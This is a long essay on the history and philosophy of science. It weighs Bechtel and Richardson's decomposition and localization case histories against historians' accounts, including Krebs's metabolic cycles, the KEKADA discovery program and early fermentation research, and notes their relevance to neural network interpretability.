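# Historians' critiques of Bechtel and Richardson's localization case histories, and what they mean for neural network interpretability

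## What did Bechtel and Richardson use historical cases to show?

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson examine how scientists work out what goes on inside systems with many interacting parts, such as a fermenting yeast cell or a brain. They argue that scientists often start by dividing the activity of the whole system into simpler component functions (decomposition) and assigning each function to a particular part of the system (localization). They support this argument with case studies, which are single historical episodes examined to support or illustrate a general claim about science. Most of the episodes come from nineteenth- and early twentieth-century biochemistry, brain science and genetics.

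The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes the book as the earliest clear statement of the "new mechanism", a movement that turned philosophers' attention from the logical structure of theories to the mechanisms that scientists look for. Historians who worked from notebooks, minutes and the debates of the time describe several of the book's episodes differently. These differences also matter for mechanistic interpretability, which explains a trained neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions. Some researchers in that field look to the history of localization for a template, meaning a historical case used as a pattern for describing, guiding or predicting research on another system.

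### Why scientists take systems apart

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science kept discovery out of their subject. Hans Reichenbach held that philosophers could use logic to assess a theory, but not to explain how anyone came to think of it. Karl Popper likewise left the origin of ideas to psychologists. In their opening chapter, *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, Bechtel and Richardson reject this division. They treat discovery as a kind of problem solving by people with limited memory, attention and patience.

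On this view, a scientist searches for an explanation much as a chess player searches for a move, and neither can check every possibility. A game of 60 moves with about 30 legal choices at each has 30⁶⁰ possible paths, or roughly 10⁸⁸. Players therefore rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that eliminate most possibilities without examining them. Every heuristic rests on an assumption about the problem and fails exactly when that assumption is false.

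Researchers who decompose a system assume that its parts interact very little. Bechtel and Richardson use an example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin to show how much work this assumption can save. Suppose a biologist wants to predict the genetic make-up of a population from its make-up at an earlier time, and has to track *n* places on the chromosomes (loci), each of which can hold any of *a* variants (alleles). If the loci are inherited independently, the biologist can treat each one separately and needs only *n*(*a* − 1) variables. If linkage between loci is significant, the biologist has to track combinations of alleles, which takes *a*ⁿ − 1 variables. With six loci and five alleles at each, the biologist needs 24 variables in the first case and 15,624 in the second.

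The assumption may be wrong, and investigators usually can't tell at the outset. Bechtel and Richardson recommend making it anyway and then seeing how closely the resulting model approximates what the system does. They think a failed decomposition is often more enlightening than a successful one, because the failure leads investigators to influences that the model omitted.

If Bechtel and Richardson are right, investigators in quite different fields should have begun with very simple assignments of functions to parts and complicated them when the evidence required it. The historical cases are meant to show that they did. Bechtel and Richardson present the two heuristics as one set among many, best suited to problems where nobody yet knows what a correct solution looks like. They answer the worry that the cases are hand-picked by saying that the heuristics are plausible on independent psychological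 grounds.

### From one part to an integrated system

Investigators who decompose a system, in Bechtel and Richardson's sense, assume that a small number of component functions together produce its activity, and that they can add up the effects of those functions or trace them one after another. To localize the functions, investigators must also hold that something in the system really performs each one, and look for evidence that it does. The part that performs a function may be spread through the system.

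Simple localization, which Bechtel and Richardson also call direct localization, treats one part of a system as responsible for the whole phenomenon. For example, somebody who knows nothing about radios might suppose that the loudspeaker produces the music. Bechtel and Richardson's own examples include the idea that the cell nucleus is responsible for genetic control. Simple localization often guides the first models in a field, but they say it seldom survives.

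A loudspeaker makes no sound on its own, so the next explanation includes more parts. The tuner selects one station's signal, a detector recovers the sound pattern from that signal, an amplifier strengthens the pattern, and the loudspeaker turns it into sound. This is complex (or indirect) localization, which assigns different component functions to different parts that interact in a roughly linear way. One can still go through the radio from end to end and say what each part contributes.

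Many radios also contain a circuit that measures the strength of the incoming signal at a late stage and turns the earlier amplifying stages up or down, so that weak and strong stations sound about equally loud. The behavior of the early stages then depends partly on what happens in later ones. With enough feedback of this kind, a system becomes integrated, meaning that its organization largely determines what each part does, so nobody can understand the parts in isolation. A radio is only mildly integrated, since an engineer can still take out the amplifier and test it on a bench. In living cells, according to Bechtel and Richardson, the parts can be so interdependent that it is hard to identify the relevant ones.

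Ablation is a standard way to find out what a part does. Researchers remove or disable the part and see what the system can no longer do. The psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that a radio may start to hum when someone removes a resistor, and that it would be silly to conclude that the resistor is a hum suppressor. Bechtel and Richardson repeat the example because they think localizations based on such deficits are often wrong. Stimulating a part and watching for an increase in some activity has the same weakness. They recommend combining several ways of disabling parts, and they count an explanation as complete only when it also covers how the parts interact in normal operation.

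Near decomposability falls between a system of quite separate parts and an integrated one. Herbert Simon, who studied problem solving and the organization of complex systems, used the term for a system whose parts interact much more strongly within themselves than with one another. He required that each subsystem behave almost independently of the others over a short time, and depend on them only in an aggregate way over a long time. In a portable radio, no particular note from the loudspeaker affects the tuner, but both run on one battery, so an evening of loud music will weaken the tuner's supply. Decomposition and localization work only if a system's parts are at least this separate.

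Simon argued that complex natural systems would usually be made of fairly independent parts. He imagined two watchmakers, each making watches of 1,000 parts and often interrupted by customers. One builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces and combines them; the other has to put every part in place before anything holds together. When interrupted, the first loses only the current subassembly and the second loses the whole watch, so the first finishes far more watches. By analogy, complex organisms should evolve more readily from stable parts of this kind. Bechtel and Richardson accept only some of this. Following the biologist Richard Levins and the philosopher William Wimsatt, they reply that parts which have come together can then specialize and adapt to one another. This makes the system less decomposable over time, so a system that began as an assembly of separable parts may no longer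 be one.

An investigator can therefore go wrong in two ways. The system may have separable parts, but not the ones the investigator thinks, as with the hum suppressor. Or it may have hardly any separable parts, in which case a better list of parts will not help much. Bechtel and Richardson look for both kinds of failure in their historical cases.

### Which episodes stand under which heading

The contents pages of the reissue, Bechtel and Richardson (2010), in *Discovering complexity*, show how the authors matched episodes to stages.

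| Chapter heading | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Identifying the Locus of Control | The cell as the place where respiration happens |
| Direct Localization | Phrenology and cerebral localization; competing models of cellular respiration |
| The Rejection of Mechanism | Flourens on the integrity of the nervous system; vitalist opposition to mechanistic physiology |
| Integrated Mechanisms | Fermentation, from the single agent zymase through a linear model to an integrated system |
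| Reconstituting the Phenomena | Classical genetics, developmental genetics, and the "one gene/one enzyme" idea |
| "Emergent" Phenomena in Interconnected Networks | Hughlings Jackson on the nervous system; parallel distributed processing; genomic regulation |

A further chapter, on complex localization, has section headings for "top-down" and "bottom-up" constraints and names no episode in them.

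Franz Joseph Gall taught in the early 1800s that distinct mental faculties have distinct organs in the brain, a doctrine called organology. Phrenology was the doctrine and popular movement that Johann Spurzheim and others built from it. The French physiologist Pierre Flourens opposed Gall. Vitalists held that physics and chemistry could not fully account for living things. "Reconstituting the phenomena" is Bechtel and Richardson's phrase for cases in which research on the parts changes what scientists think they are explaining. Parallel distributed processing was the artificial neural network research of the 1980s.

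The chapters are ordered by the stages of the argument and only loosely by date. Brain science appears in three places, with Gall under direct localization, Flourens under the rejection of mechanism, and Hughlings Jackson near the end. But Bechtel and Richardson take fermentation research through all the stages in a single chapter. If that research did not go from one agent to a linear pathway to an integrated system, the book loses its clearest example of the whole sequence. The chapter on networks ends with a section on mechanistic explanations "without functional decomposition and localization", so Bechtel and Richardson did not think that the two heuristics always succeed.

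### Rational reconstruction and Whig history

Bechtel and Richardson acknowledge that their descriptions are idealized and that they largely set aside individual eccentricities and social circumstances. Their cases are therefore close to rational reconstructions, which retell a scientific episode by keeping the reasoning a philosopher finds relevant and leaving out or rearranging the rest.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the best-known defence of the practice in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1970). He argued that every theory of scientific method gives the historian an "internal history", the part of the past that the theory can explain as rational. The rest is "external history", which belongs to psychology and sociology and must supplement every reconstruction. Which events count as internal depends on the theory of method. Schindler's *Beyond footnotes* gives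 the example of Mercury. In 1859 astronomers found a shift in the planet's orbit that Newtonian physics could not account for, but physicists kept Newton's theory for another 56 years. Popper held that scientists should give up refuted theories, so on his view this looks irrational and belongs to external history. Lakatos's view makes it internal, because physicists were reasonably defending a productive research programme. Lakatos wanted philosophers to compare theories of method partly by how much history each could explain as rational.

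So far this proposal is only about explanation, so it raises no problem of accuracy. But Lakatos also suggested that a writer could put the internal history in the main text and use footnotes to report how the actual history "misbehaved", and that internal history might sometimes be a "radically improved version" of the facts. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, replied at the same meeting. His comments, *Notes on Lakatos* (1970), open with warm praise for Lakatos's earlier work, but Kuhn concluded, as Schindler quotes him, that what Lakatos took for history was "not history at all but philosophy fabricating examples". This is a logical problem because a philosopher who has adjusted an episode to fit a theory of method cannot then offer the episode as evidence for that theory.

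Lakatos later called the footnote remark an unsuccessful joke and said he had never written history like that, but he had done so at least once. The chemist William Prout believed that all atomic weights are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Lakatos portrayed him as knowing that chlorine's measured weight was 35.5 and still insisting on 36, when Prout actually believed the figure was 36. The correction is in a footnote. Schindler considers the distortion minor, partly because Lakatos did not aim to explain what individual scientists believed, and maintains that one can reconstruct the logic of an episode and still report the facts correctly.

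That excuse helps Bechtel and Richardson less, because their theory is about how investigators think. Booksellers' copy for the 1993 edition of their book describes an account that aims to be psychologically and historically realistic. A mistake about what Prout believed leaves Lakatos's theory of rational method largely unaffected, but a similar mistake about a physiologist's reasons for localizing a function would remove some of the evidence that physiologists reason as Bechtel and Richardson say.

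Whig history is a separate fault, though the two often occur together. Whig historians select and judge past events by how far those events led to present beliefs. The name comes from Herbert Butterfield, who criticized British historians for describing their country's past as steady progress towards the constitution of their own day. Dimitrakos, in *Kuhn's Philosophy of History of Science and the Defense of Scientific Rationality*, lists "radical anti-presentism", in effect a complete refusal to write history of this kind, among the three tenets of Kuhn's approach. Bechtel and Richardson are not obviously Whigs, since they discuss failed theories at some length and say that obsolete stages made later ones possible. Still, telling history as a sequence that ends in integrated systems can easily lead a writer to describe each earlier theory by how far it was from that end.

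### Five kinds of inaccuracy

Comparing a philosopher's account with a historian's takes a more precise word than "inaccurate", because some errors would weaken the book's argument and others would hardly affect it.

A writer may leave out a participant or a cause. A quick account of brain localization can go straight from Gall to Paul Broca, the French surgeon who linked speech loss to damage in a particular region of the brain. *The birth of localization theory* (2010) also includes Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud and Ernest Auburtin (spelled "Aubertin" there), who, like Broca, argued for localization from clinical cases of speech loss. Bechtel and Richardson say in advance that they will omit a lot. An omission becomes serious when the missing person supplied the reasoning, or when a missing cause explains the outcome better than the heuristic does.

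Changing the order of events would do more damage, because the book's main claim is about a sequence and the dates are part of the evidence. If investigators in some field had proposed feedback among several parts before anyone tried a single-part explanation, that field would count against the claim. A retelling that put the single-part explanation first would hide that evidence.

Lakatos's account of Prout illustrates a third error, attributing reasons that nobody gave. This error is easy to make when a scientist's published conclusion matches the one a heuristic would have led to. The scientist may have reached it in another way, and a published paper does not always show how, which is why notebooks are valuable.

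It is harder to notice when a writer sorts people into later categories. Earlier historians of brain science had divided its theories into two camps, one giving specific functions to specific parts and the other treating the brain as a single unit. Tizard, in *Theories of brain localization from Flourens to Lashley*, objected that nobody since Gall's time, including Flourens, had held either theory in so pure a form. Similarly, no nineteenth-century physiologist used the terms "direct localization" and "integrated system". Historians need some vocabulary, so they can reasonably use later terms, but a label misleads when it credits a person with a belief he did not have. Schindler considers this kind of problem, where a writer's theory shapes the description of the facts, more serious than biased selection, because careful checking of individual facts may not expose it.

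Finally, a writer may end the story too early. In 1842 the chemist Justus Liebig worked out a complete scheme of animal nutrition from the composition of food and waste, assuming that animals only break substances down. An account that stopped there would make reasoning from the whole to the parts look successful. Claude Bernard later showed that animals also build up substances they need, and the scheme collapsed. Bechtel and Richardson include the collapse and use the case as a warning. Their longer cases can be tested the same way, by asking whether the lesson would change if the account continued for another twenty years.

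### Who has criticized the book's history

Direct criticism is scarce. The philosopher of biology Lindley Darden reviewed the book for *Biology and Philosophy* in an essay also titled *Discovering Complexity* (Darden 1996). (The publisher gives the year as 1996, but *Lindley Darden Publications* gives 1997.) The essay cites nine works, all by philosophers of science, and no historian's study of respiration, fermentation or the brain. This suggests that it discusses discovery and explanation more than it checks the episodes against the historical record. Darden also endorsed the 2010 reissue of Bechtel and Richardson, as did the philosopher Paul Thagard, who called the original edition a landmark in the philosophy of science. These cover endorsements are not evidence for or against the accuracy of the book's history.

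Most of the historians whose accounts differ from Bechtel and Richardson's were not writing about their book, so the differences should not be described as a quarrel. *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century*, Robert Young's study of brain localization from Gall to the physiologist David Ferrier, was published in 1970, more than twenty years before the book. Frederic Holmes used the biochemist Hans Krebs's laboratory notebooks to reconstruct Krebs's work, and Marjorie Lorch went back to the discussions around Broca's case of 1861. Both were studying the episodes for their own sake.

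Young warned that simply stating that Ferrier and Hughlings Jackson got their idea of cerebral localization from phrenology would "convey a false impression", since Ferrier alone drew on three sources. The warning applies to anyone who traces a direct line from Gall to the later experimenters. It would count against Bechtel and Richardson's history if they do this, which a reader can settle only by comparing the two texts.

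## How did Krebs reach his metabolic cycles, according to his notebooks?

Hans Krebs discovered the ornithine cycle (1932), in which the liver makes urea, and the citric acid cycle (1937), through which cells oxidize their food. He is not one of the main cases in Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity*. Its chapter and section headings name no episode from his career, although cellular respiration, which includes the citric acid cycle, comes up under two of them. The volume of Frederic Holmes's two-volume Krebs biography that covers the citric acid cycle appeared in 1993, the same year as the book, so Bechtel and Richardson can hardly have drawn on it. We don't have two full accounts of this episode to compare. But Krebs's notebooks survive, and we can use them to ask whether a very successful investigator worked by decomposition and localization at all.

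### How Holmes used the notebooks

Historians can easily describe a discovery as a short, logical route to the answer because they know how the research ended, which the researchers did not. To prevent this, Holmes narrated the work day by day from the notebooks and avoided compressing it, according to *In search of that Eureka moment* (2005), Times Higher Education's review of his posthumously published book *Investigative Pathways*. For Krebs, he compared the notebooks with the published papers, letters, and interviews he taped with Krebs in 1976 and 1977.

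Interviews alone would not have been enough, because scientists misremember. Eleven years after mapping part of a virus's genes, the biologist Seymour Benzer wrote that he had immediately seen the significance of one result. When he and Holmes later went through his laboratory records, they found that the events leading to this insight took 15 months, as Allan Franklin reports in his review of the same book for American Scientist (2005). Matthew Meselson, who helped to show how DNA copies itself, told Holmes about a decisive image with three bands of DNA, but later could not find it among his films. Holmes treated the written record as fallible too. Meselson's records were incomplete and some of their labels were ambiguous, so Holmes combined them with Meselson's memories in his final account.

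Notebooks also leave out what happens away from the bench. In *Scientific Writing and Scientific Discovery* (1987), Holmes used drafts of Antoine Lavoisier's papers to argue that scientists sometimes work out an idea while writing it up.

Krebs remembered the citric acid cycle as the result of a very slow, evolutionary process that lasted five years. In *Der historische Ursprung des Krebs-Cyclus*, a lecture on the cycle's historical origin, Holmes (1998) agreed that it took five years, but he found several separate lines of work with different aims in the notebooks rather than a single process.

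### Urea, 1931 and 1932

When animals break down protein, they are left with nitrogen in the form of ammonia, which is poisonous. Mammals turn it into urea in the liver and excrete it. The overall reaction is simple:

2 NH₃ + CO₂ → CO(NH₂)₂ + H₂O

Ammonia and carbon dioxide give urea and water. Biochemists had several theories about the steps in between but no good way to choose among them.

Krebs worked as an assistant to the biochemist Otto Warburg from 1926 to 1930. According to the catalogue of his papers by the Centre for Scientific Archives, he joined the Department of Medicine at Freiburg in April 1931. Holmes writes that he brought little to his independent research beyond Warburg's methods, which he was generally convinced would be useful for studying metabolism. The main method was to put a thin slice of living tissue into a salt solution in a closed flask connected to a manometer,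 which measures gas pressure. The pressure changes as the tissue takes up oxygen or gives off carbon dioxide, so the investigator can calculate how much gas it has used or produced. The same apparatus can measure urea, because the enzyme urease splits urea and releases carbon dioxide. One liver provides many slices, so Krebs could compare several substances quickly.

Krebs was not trained well enough in organic chemistry to work out likely reaction mechanisms on paper. According to Holmes, he instead took possible reactions from the current literature and tested whether they occurred in tissue, spending little time on how plausible they were in theory. He and his assistant Kurt Henseleit therefore began with routine tests of older theories about urea. The substances they tested included alanine and other amino acids, the building blocks of protein.

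One of the substances they tried was ornithine, a less common amino acid. In November 1931 Henseleit added some to liver slices together with ammonia, and the slices made much more urea than expected. Simon's *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* lists Krebs's surprise at this result alongside Faraday's surprise that a moving magnet produced a current. The reason for the effect was not obvious, and Krebs and Henseleit did not publish an explanation until the following spring.

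Ornithine and urea each contain two nitrogen atoms, so the extra urea might simply have been made from the ornithine. If so, each molecule of ornithine could supply the nitrogen for at most one molecule of urea. This can be tested by adding very little ornithine and plenty of ammonia. If the slices make more urea than the ornithine could account for, most of the nitrogen is coming from the ammonia. Krebs and Henseleit concluded that it was, and that ornithine acts as a catalyst, which takes part in a reaction without being used up.

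A catalyst of this kind has to be regenerated, and an older finding helped show how. Albrecht Kossel and Henry Dakin had discovered in 1904 that an enzyme, arginase, splits the amino acid arginine into ornithine and urea. Paigen (1951), a Caltech thesis, adds that earlier workers had found arginase only in the livers of animals that excrete most of their nitrogen as urea. If liver tissue could also turn ornithine back into arginine by adding ammonia and carbon dioxide, then a small amount of ornithine could be reused many times, with each molecule producing one molecule of urea per cycle.

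Turning ornithine into arginine in a single step would require one molecule of carbon dioxide and two of ammonia to join it at once. Citrulline offered an intermediate stage. It was a recent discovery: the Japanese chemist Mitsunori Wada had described it in 1930 as a new amino acid in watermelon juice. Citrulline has one of the two extra nitrogen atoms that distinguish arginine from ornithine, and Krebs and Henseleit showed that it too acted catalytically. With citrulline included, the scheme has three reactions:

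1. ornithine + ammonia + carbon dioxide → citrulline + water
2. citrulline + ammonia → arginine + water
3. arginine + water → ornithine + urea

Adding the three together cancels the ornithine, citrulline and arginine and leaves the overall equation for urea.

By Holmes's count, the whole investigation took nine months. He also noticed that Krebs's first publications contain no circular diagram. Krebs set out two ordinary reactions in a line, and soon three with citrulline, and left readers to notice that a product of the last is an ingredient of the first. He called the process a *Kreislauf*, or circulation, of ornithine, a word he borrowed from Otto Meyerhof's description of lactic acid. English-speaking biochemists translated it as "cycle". Holmes thinks this helps to explain why Krebs never believed he had found a new general concept.

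Details of the scheme have since changed. In the modern diagram in Zouhar's *Jak Krebs přišel na syntézu močoviny* (How Krebs came upon the synthesis of urea), the second nitrogen atom comes from the amino acid aspartate instead of directly from ammonia. Some reactions take place in the mitochondria, small compartments within the cell, and the others outside them. Krebs and Henseleit could not have seen this division because they used slices, in which most cells stay whole.

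### Citric acid, 1933 to 1937

Holmes looked for the source of Krebs's insight and found that biochemists had been discussing cycles throughout the 1920s. Krebs's colleagues Hans Kornberg and Derek Williamson, however, wrote in their memoir of him that biochemists had previously thought of metabolic pathways as linear or branched, and that the idea of a cycle was surprisingly new. A philosopher could easily use their account as an example of investigators moving from a linear model to a more integrated one.

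Between 1914 and 1920 the Swedish biochemist Torsten Thunberg looked for intermediates, the substances that tissues form on the way from food to carbon dioxide and water. He added candidates to tissue extracts along with methylene blue, a dye that can take up hydrogen when no oxygen is present. If a candidate gave up hydrogen to the dye, it might be an intermediate. Succinic, fumaric, malic and oxaloacetic acid were among the acids that passed the test. Under the theory of the time, acetic acid had to give up two hydrogen atoms, but its composition did not fit. Thunberg suggested that two molecules of acetic acid each give up one hydrogen atom and join to make succinic acid.

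This suggestion makes the reactions a loop. Succinic acid is converted through the other acids to pyruvic acid and then to acetic acid, which forms succinic acid again. In the early 1920s Heinrich Wieland, Franz Knoop and Thunberg's student Gunnar Ahlgren each proposed a version of this loop. By 1930 researchers had evidence for every reaction except the joining of two molecules of acetic acid.

Krebs took up the subject in February 1933 and began by testing the substances in this scheme. He then moved on to a theory about fatty acids, to ketone bodies (products of fat breakdown), and back to acetic and pyruvic acid, with no decisive result. In April the new Nazi civil service law forced him out of his laboratory. He resumed the work at Cambridge in June. Researchers had long known that citric acid stimulates respiration, but nobody could connect it to the other intermediates. Krebs thought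 of several possible connections that summer, but his experiments supported none of them. By December he felt he could get no further, and he spent most of the next two years on amino acids.

Krebs returned to the problem in 1936 with a different pattern in mind, the dismutation, in which two molecules react so that one is oxidized and the other reduced. This allows oxidation without oxygen. The newly worked-out pathway for breaking down sugar without oxygen contained two such reactions. In February, while testing an old scheme for the formation of amino acids, Krebs found a dismutation in liver tissue, and over the next four months he found several more. In July he announced in *Nature* that he had found some of the steps in the breakdown of carbohydrates, and he proposed a linear sequence.

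The scheme became less convincing as Krebs collected more data. His measurements often allowed more than one interpretation, and by the autumn he was presenting the scheme much more tentatively. He did find that tissues form citric acid, but too slowly for it to be on the main route, so he treated it as a side reaction. Holmes found no return to the idea of a metabolic cycle in the surviving records of Krebs's discussions of the scheme from this period.

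In the third week of April 1937, Krebs read a short paper by Carl Martius and Knoop on how animal tissues break down citric acid. They proposed a series of steps from citric acid to α-ketoglutaric acid, which was already linked to the chain from succinic to oxaloacetic acid. Krebs had shown the previous autumn that tissues can make citric acid from acids in that chain. He now had a route from citric acid back to the chain, so the formation of citric acid no longer looked like a side reaction.

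Krebs and his research assistant William Arthur Johnson needed only a few days to confirm the new route in pigeon breast muscle, using inhibitors to block later reactions so that the intermediates would build up. On June 4 Johnson found that oxaloacetic acid alone produced citric acid, and did so faster than oxaloacetic and pyruvic acid together. Krebs therefore gave up his idea that this step was a dismutation. Three days later Johnson added a small amount of citric acid to tissue, and the extra oxygen the tissue absorbed was more than twice the amount needed to oxidize the citric acid completely. The citric acid had to be helping to oxidize something else, and Krebs inferred that the tissue was regenerating the citric acid. As with ornithine, an effect too large for the amount added indicated that the substance was acting as a catalyst.

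Borrell recounts in *Nature rejects Krebs's paper, 1937* that Krebs quickly wrote a short paper and sent it to *Nature*, which turned it down. Krebs published a fuller version in *Enzymologia* in 1937. Holmes calculates that four years and four months had passed since Krebs first looked for these intermediates, and that he had deliberately looked for a cycle only in the last few weeks. Other people had supplied the idea of a closed loop and most of the reactions in it.

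### A program that discovers the ornithine cycle

Holmes published a detailed study of the urea work in 1980. Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon, who introduced near decomposability, used it to write the computer program KEKADA, which they presented in *The processes of scientific discovery* (1988). They wanted to learn what rules of thumb Krebs had used, and how specific these were to biochemistry or to Krebs.

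As Kulkarni and Simon (1990) describe it in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, the program holds a set of hypotheses, each with a record of the experiments for and against it. It selects one hypothesis, proposes an experiment, and sets a range within which the result should fall. For example, the range might be 2 to 10 units for the rate at which liver slices produce urea when given ornithine and ammonia. The user then enters a result. If the result is 6, the program updates its record for that hypothesis. If it is 20, the program treats it as a surprise, stops its current task, and generates new hypotheses about it.

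The program has several strategies for following up a surprise. It can try to make the effect larger by changing the apparatus, test whether related substances have the same effect, leave out ingredients one at a time to see which matter, or look for a connection with another unexplained effect. Another strategy, "divide and conquer", is very close to decomposition. If a process has known subprocesses, the program checks whether one of them is behaving unexpectedly by testing it separately.

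The run Kulkarni and Simon describe in most detail concerns a later discovery by Krebs. The program starts from the surprising fact that ornithine produces ammonia in kidney slices. It tests other amino acids, finds the same effect, and concludes that amino acids in general lose their amino groups there. One of them, glutamic acid, yields less keto acid (the other product of the reaction) than expected. Adding arsenite, which blocks certain reactions, unexpectedly increases the ammonia as well. The program therefore tests whether a side reaction is using up ammonia, and finds that glutamic acid and ammonia combine to form glutamine, as Krebs had found.

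KEKADA also rediscovered the ornithine cycle. Kulkarni and Simon report that it solved two problems from outside Krebs's work, the structure of alcohol and the production of electric current by magnetism. Of its 43 heuristics, 28 are independent of any field, and it used 31 in more than one task. They conclude that it models Krebs's heuristics well but would not make a good experimental scientist, because scientists have many more heuristics.

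KEKADA's most obvious omission is Henseleit. Downes points out in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* that for much of the time Henseleit did all the experiments and kept all the notes, while Krebs worked on theory and other projects. They made the discovery together, but KEKADA models one mind. Downes concedes that somebody could write a program with two interacting problem solvers, but he objects that Simon claimed to have a sufficient account of discovery without one.

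Downes's second objection applies to anyone who tries to infer a scientist's reasoning from a notebook. Simon treated notebooks much like the reports that subjects in psychology experiments give just after finishing a task. But scientists write notes at the end of an experiment or a day, mostly to record results. The physicist Robert Millikan's notebooks contain columns of figures with comments such as "beautiful, publish this". One could use notes like these to reconstruct the social life of a laboratory just as well as one person's thinking.

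KEKADA also differs from Krebs in that it discards its earlier goals when it gets a surprising result. Krebs was easily diverted too, but Holmes found that he often returned to lines of work he had dropped, and his discovery of the citric acid cycle depended on his doing so.

Success at rediscovery is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Weber, in *Philosophy of Experimental Biology*, argues that such a program can show at most that certain rules are sufficient to produce a plausible hypothesis, and only if the programmers have not built the solution into the rules. He thinks that existing discovery programs fail this condition. Kulkarni and Simon would answer that none of KEKADA's heuristics is specific to one problem. This rules out the crudest way of building in the solution. But 15 of the 43 are specific to a field, and Kulkarni and Simon chose the rules after reading how Krebs succeeded.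 Because they relied on that history, Holmes's account and the program are not independent evidence about Krebs's method.

### Starting from both men's notebooks

According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, the complete notebooks of both Krebs and Henseleit survive, and Gerd Graßhoff, Michael May and Kärin Nickelsen analysed a new edition of them before simulating the discovery in a program called the Urea Modeler. The simulation covers matters that KEKADA, Kulkarni and Simon's program, largely takes as given, including the role of the apparatus and how Krebs and Henseleit found and corrected mistakes. Graßhoff and May criticized KEKADA in the mid-1990s, and Simon wrote a reply defending its design.

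The two groups agreed that discovery has a method, though they disagreed about the model. Graßhoff and his colleagues held that they could explain the urea discovery, and others in physics and astronomy, with methodological rules. Some rules were specific to a field, while others, such as those for proposing and evaluating causal hypotheses, appeared in all the cases.

Graßhoff (1998), in *The discovery of the urea cycle*, also gives a reason for going beyond narrative. Saying that an event contributed to a discovery implies that things would have gone differently without it, and a description of what happened cannot establish that. With a simulation, one can remove a rule and run the program again. This is ablation applied to a model of a scientist, and it has a familiar weakness. If the program fails without its rule about surprises, the rule is necessary in that program, but Krebs might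 have made the discovery another way. Both simulations also leave out anything Krebs and Henseleit said to each other but never wrote down.

### Was there a strategy?

One could read Holmes's account as evidence that Krebs had no general strategy. He tested what he found in the literature, moved on when it failed, and spent a year on a linear scheme before changing direction after reading someone else's paper. Holmes says the research sometimes looked like routine work without foresight. Krebs's general ideas about metabolic cycles also came late. He first published them in 1947, after he had found two cycles.

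This reading leaves out too much of what Holmes describes. Krebs applied the same standards repeatedly. He required a candidate to react fast enough to belong to the main route, and he set citric acid aside in 1936 because it seemed too slow. He recognized a catalyst by the size of its effect in both 1932 and 1937. These strategies are much more specific than "divide the system into functions and assign them to parts". Holmes thought that each investigation was unique and personal but also shared features with scientific research in general. The finer-grained reading is better, although two cycles found by one man are not much evidence that other scientists work the same way.

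It also leaves room for decomposition, but at a stage before Krebs's own work. By 1930 biochemists broadly agreed on what kinds of reaction to expect, which substances were plausible intermediates, and what a substance had to do to count as one. They had already decided to explain metabolism as a series of small chemical steps. Krebs inherited this decomposition and filled it in, so his notebooks would not show him choosing it.

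Krebs got much further with decomposition than with localization. He assigned some functions to organs, showing, for instance, that amino acids lose their amino groups in the kidney, not in the liver, as earlier workers had assumed. But only the last of the three steps in the ornithine cycle had a known enzyme. Krebs and Henseleit could establish the order of the reactions without knowing what carried out the other two or where in the cell they happened. This does not contradict Bechtel and Richardson, who allow that the part performing a function may be spread through the system.

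The order of the models is a more serious problem if one expects every investigator to go through the same stages. Biochemists at first expected each class of food to break down through its own linear pathway, and by the early 1920s several of them had proposed a cycle. The field as a whole thus moved in roughly the order Bechtel and Richardson describe. Krebs, however, tested the cyclic scheme in 1933, proposed a simpler, linear one in 1936, and returned to a cycle in 1937. A cycle is not automatically an integrated system in Bechtel and Richardson's sense, since one can still study its reactions one at a time, but it is less linear than the scheme Krebs proposed in 1936.

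## Did research on fermentation move from one enzyme to an integrated system?

Bechtel and Richardson describe three successive explanations of how yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. In their account, biochemists first attributed the whole process to zymase, a single enzyme (a protein that speeds up a particular reaction). They then replaced zymase with a linear chain of reactions. Finally, they arrived at an integrated system, in which the reactions are linked by phosphate and coenzymes (small molecules that some enzymes need to work).

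Bechtel knew this history well. *Building Interlevel Theories* (Bechtel 1986) follows the chemistry from 1897 to 1941 through the original papers and cites the historians Holmes and Robert Kohler. Bechtel also edited the volume that included Holmes's essay on metabolism before the Krebs cycle. A useful way to assess the three-stage outline is to compare it with the evidence in Bechtel's own paper and in what the chemists wrote at the time.

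### How long was zymase a single enzyme?

In 1896 the bacteriologist Hans Buchner and his brother Eduard, a chemist, were grinding yeast with sand to extract the cell contents for medical use. The juice they squeezed out spoiled quickly. The usual antiseptics were unsuitable, so they added sugar as a preservative, and Eduard noticed that the sugar was fermenting although the juice contained no yeast cells. Arthur Harden, a chemist who worked on the same problem, gives this account in *Alcoholic Fermentation* (1914) and describes the discovery as apparently a matter of chance. *The background to Eduard Buchner's discovery of cell-free fermentation* (Kohler, 1971) is indexed under the history of immunology as well as chemistry, which fits the medical purpose of the juice.

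Other people had looked for such a juice on purpose. In 1846 the chemist Lüdersdorff ground a gram of yeast for an hour and got no gas from it. Louis Pasteur tried grinding and freezing the cells, also without success. The idea they were testing dates from at least 1858, when Moritz Traube proposed that all fermentations are due to definite chemical substances made by living cells. Simple localization therefore did come first, as a hypothesis, and it guided several failed experiments but not the one that worked.

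Buchner's first report, *Alcoholic fermentation without yeast cells* (1897), supports the book's description of the single-enzyme stage. Buchner attributed fermentation to one dissolved substance, "doubtless a protein", and named it zymase. But he wrote that he had done too few experiments to settle its nature. He was unsure whether to count it among the known enzymes, because those only split substances by adding water, a much simpler reaction than fermentation. He thought zymase was closer to the living protoplasm (the material inside the cell) than invertin, the yeast enzyme that splits cane sugar.

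Some of Buchner's contemporaries never accepted that a single agent caused fermentation. Richard Neumeister, whose criticism Harden dates to 1897, and Augustyn Wroblewski held that several enzymes in the cell contributed to it. Buchner soon gave up the single enzyme too. In a footnote to *Weitere Versuche über die zellfreie Gärung*, Buchner and Antoni (1905) report that Buchner and Jakob Meisenheimer had just traced fermentation to two enzymes, one that turned sugar into lactic acid and another that turned lactic acid into alcohol and carbon dioxide. Buchner and Antoni kept "zymase" as a collective name because they could not separate the two in their experiments.

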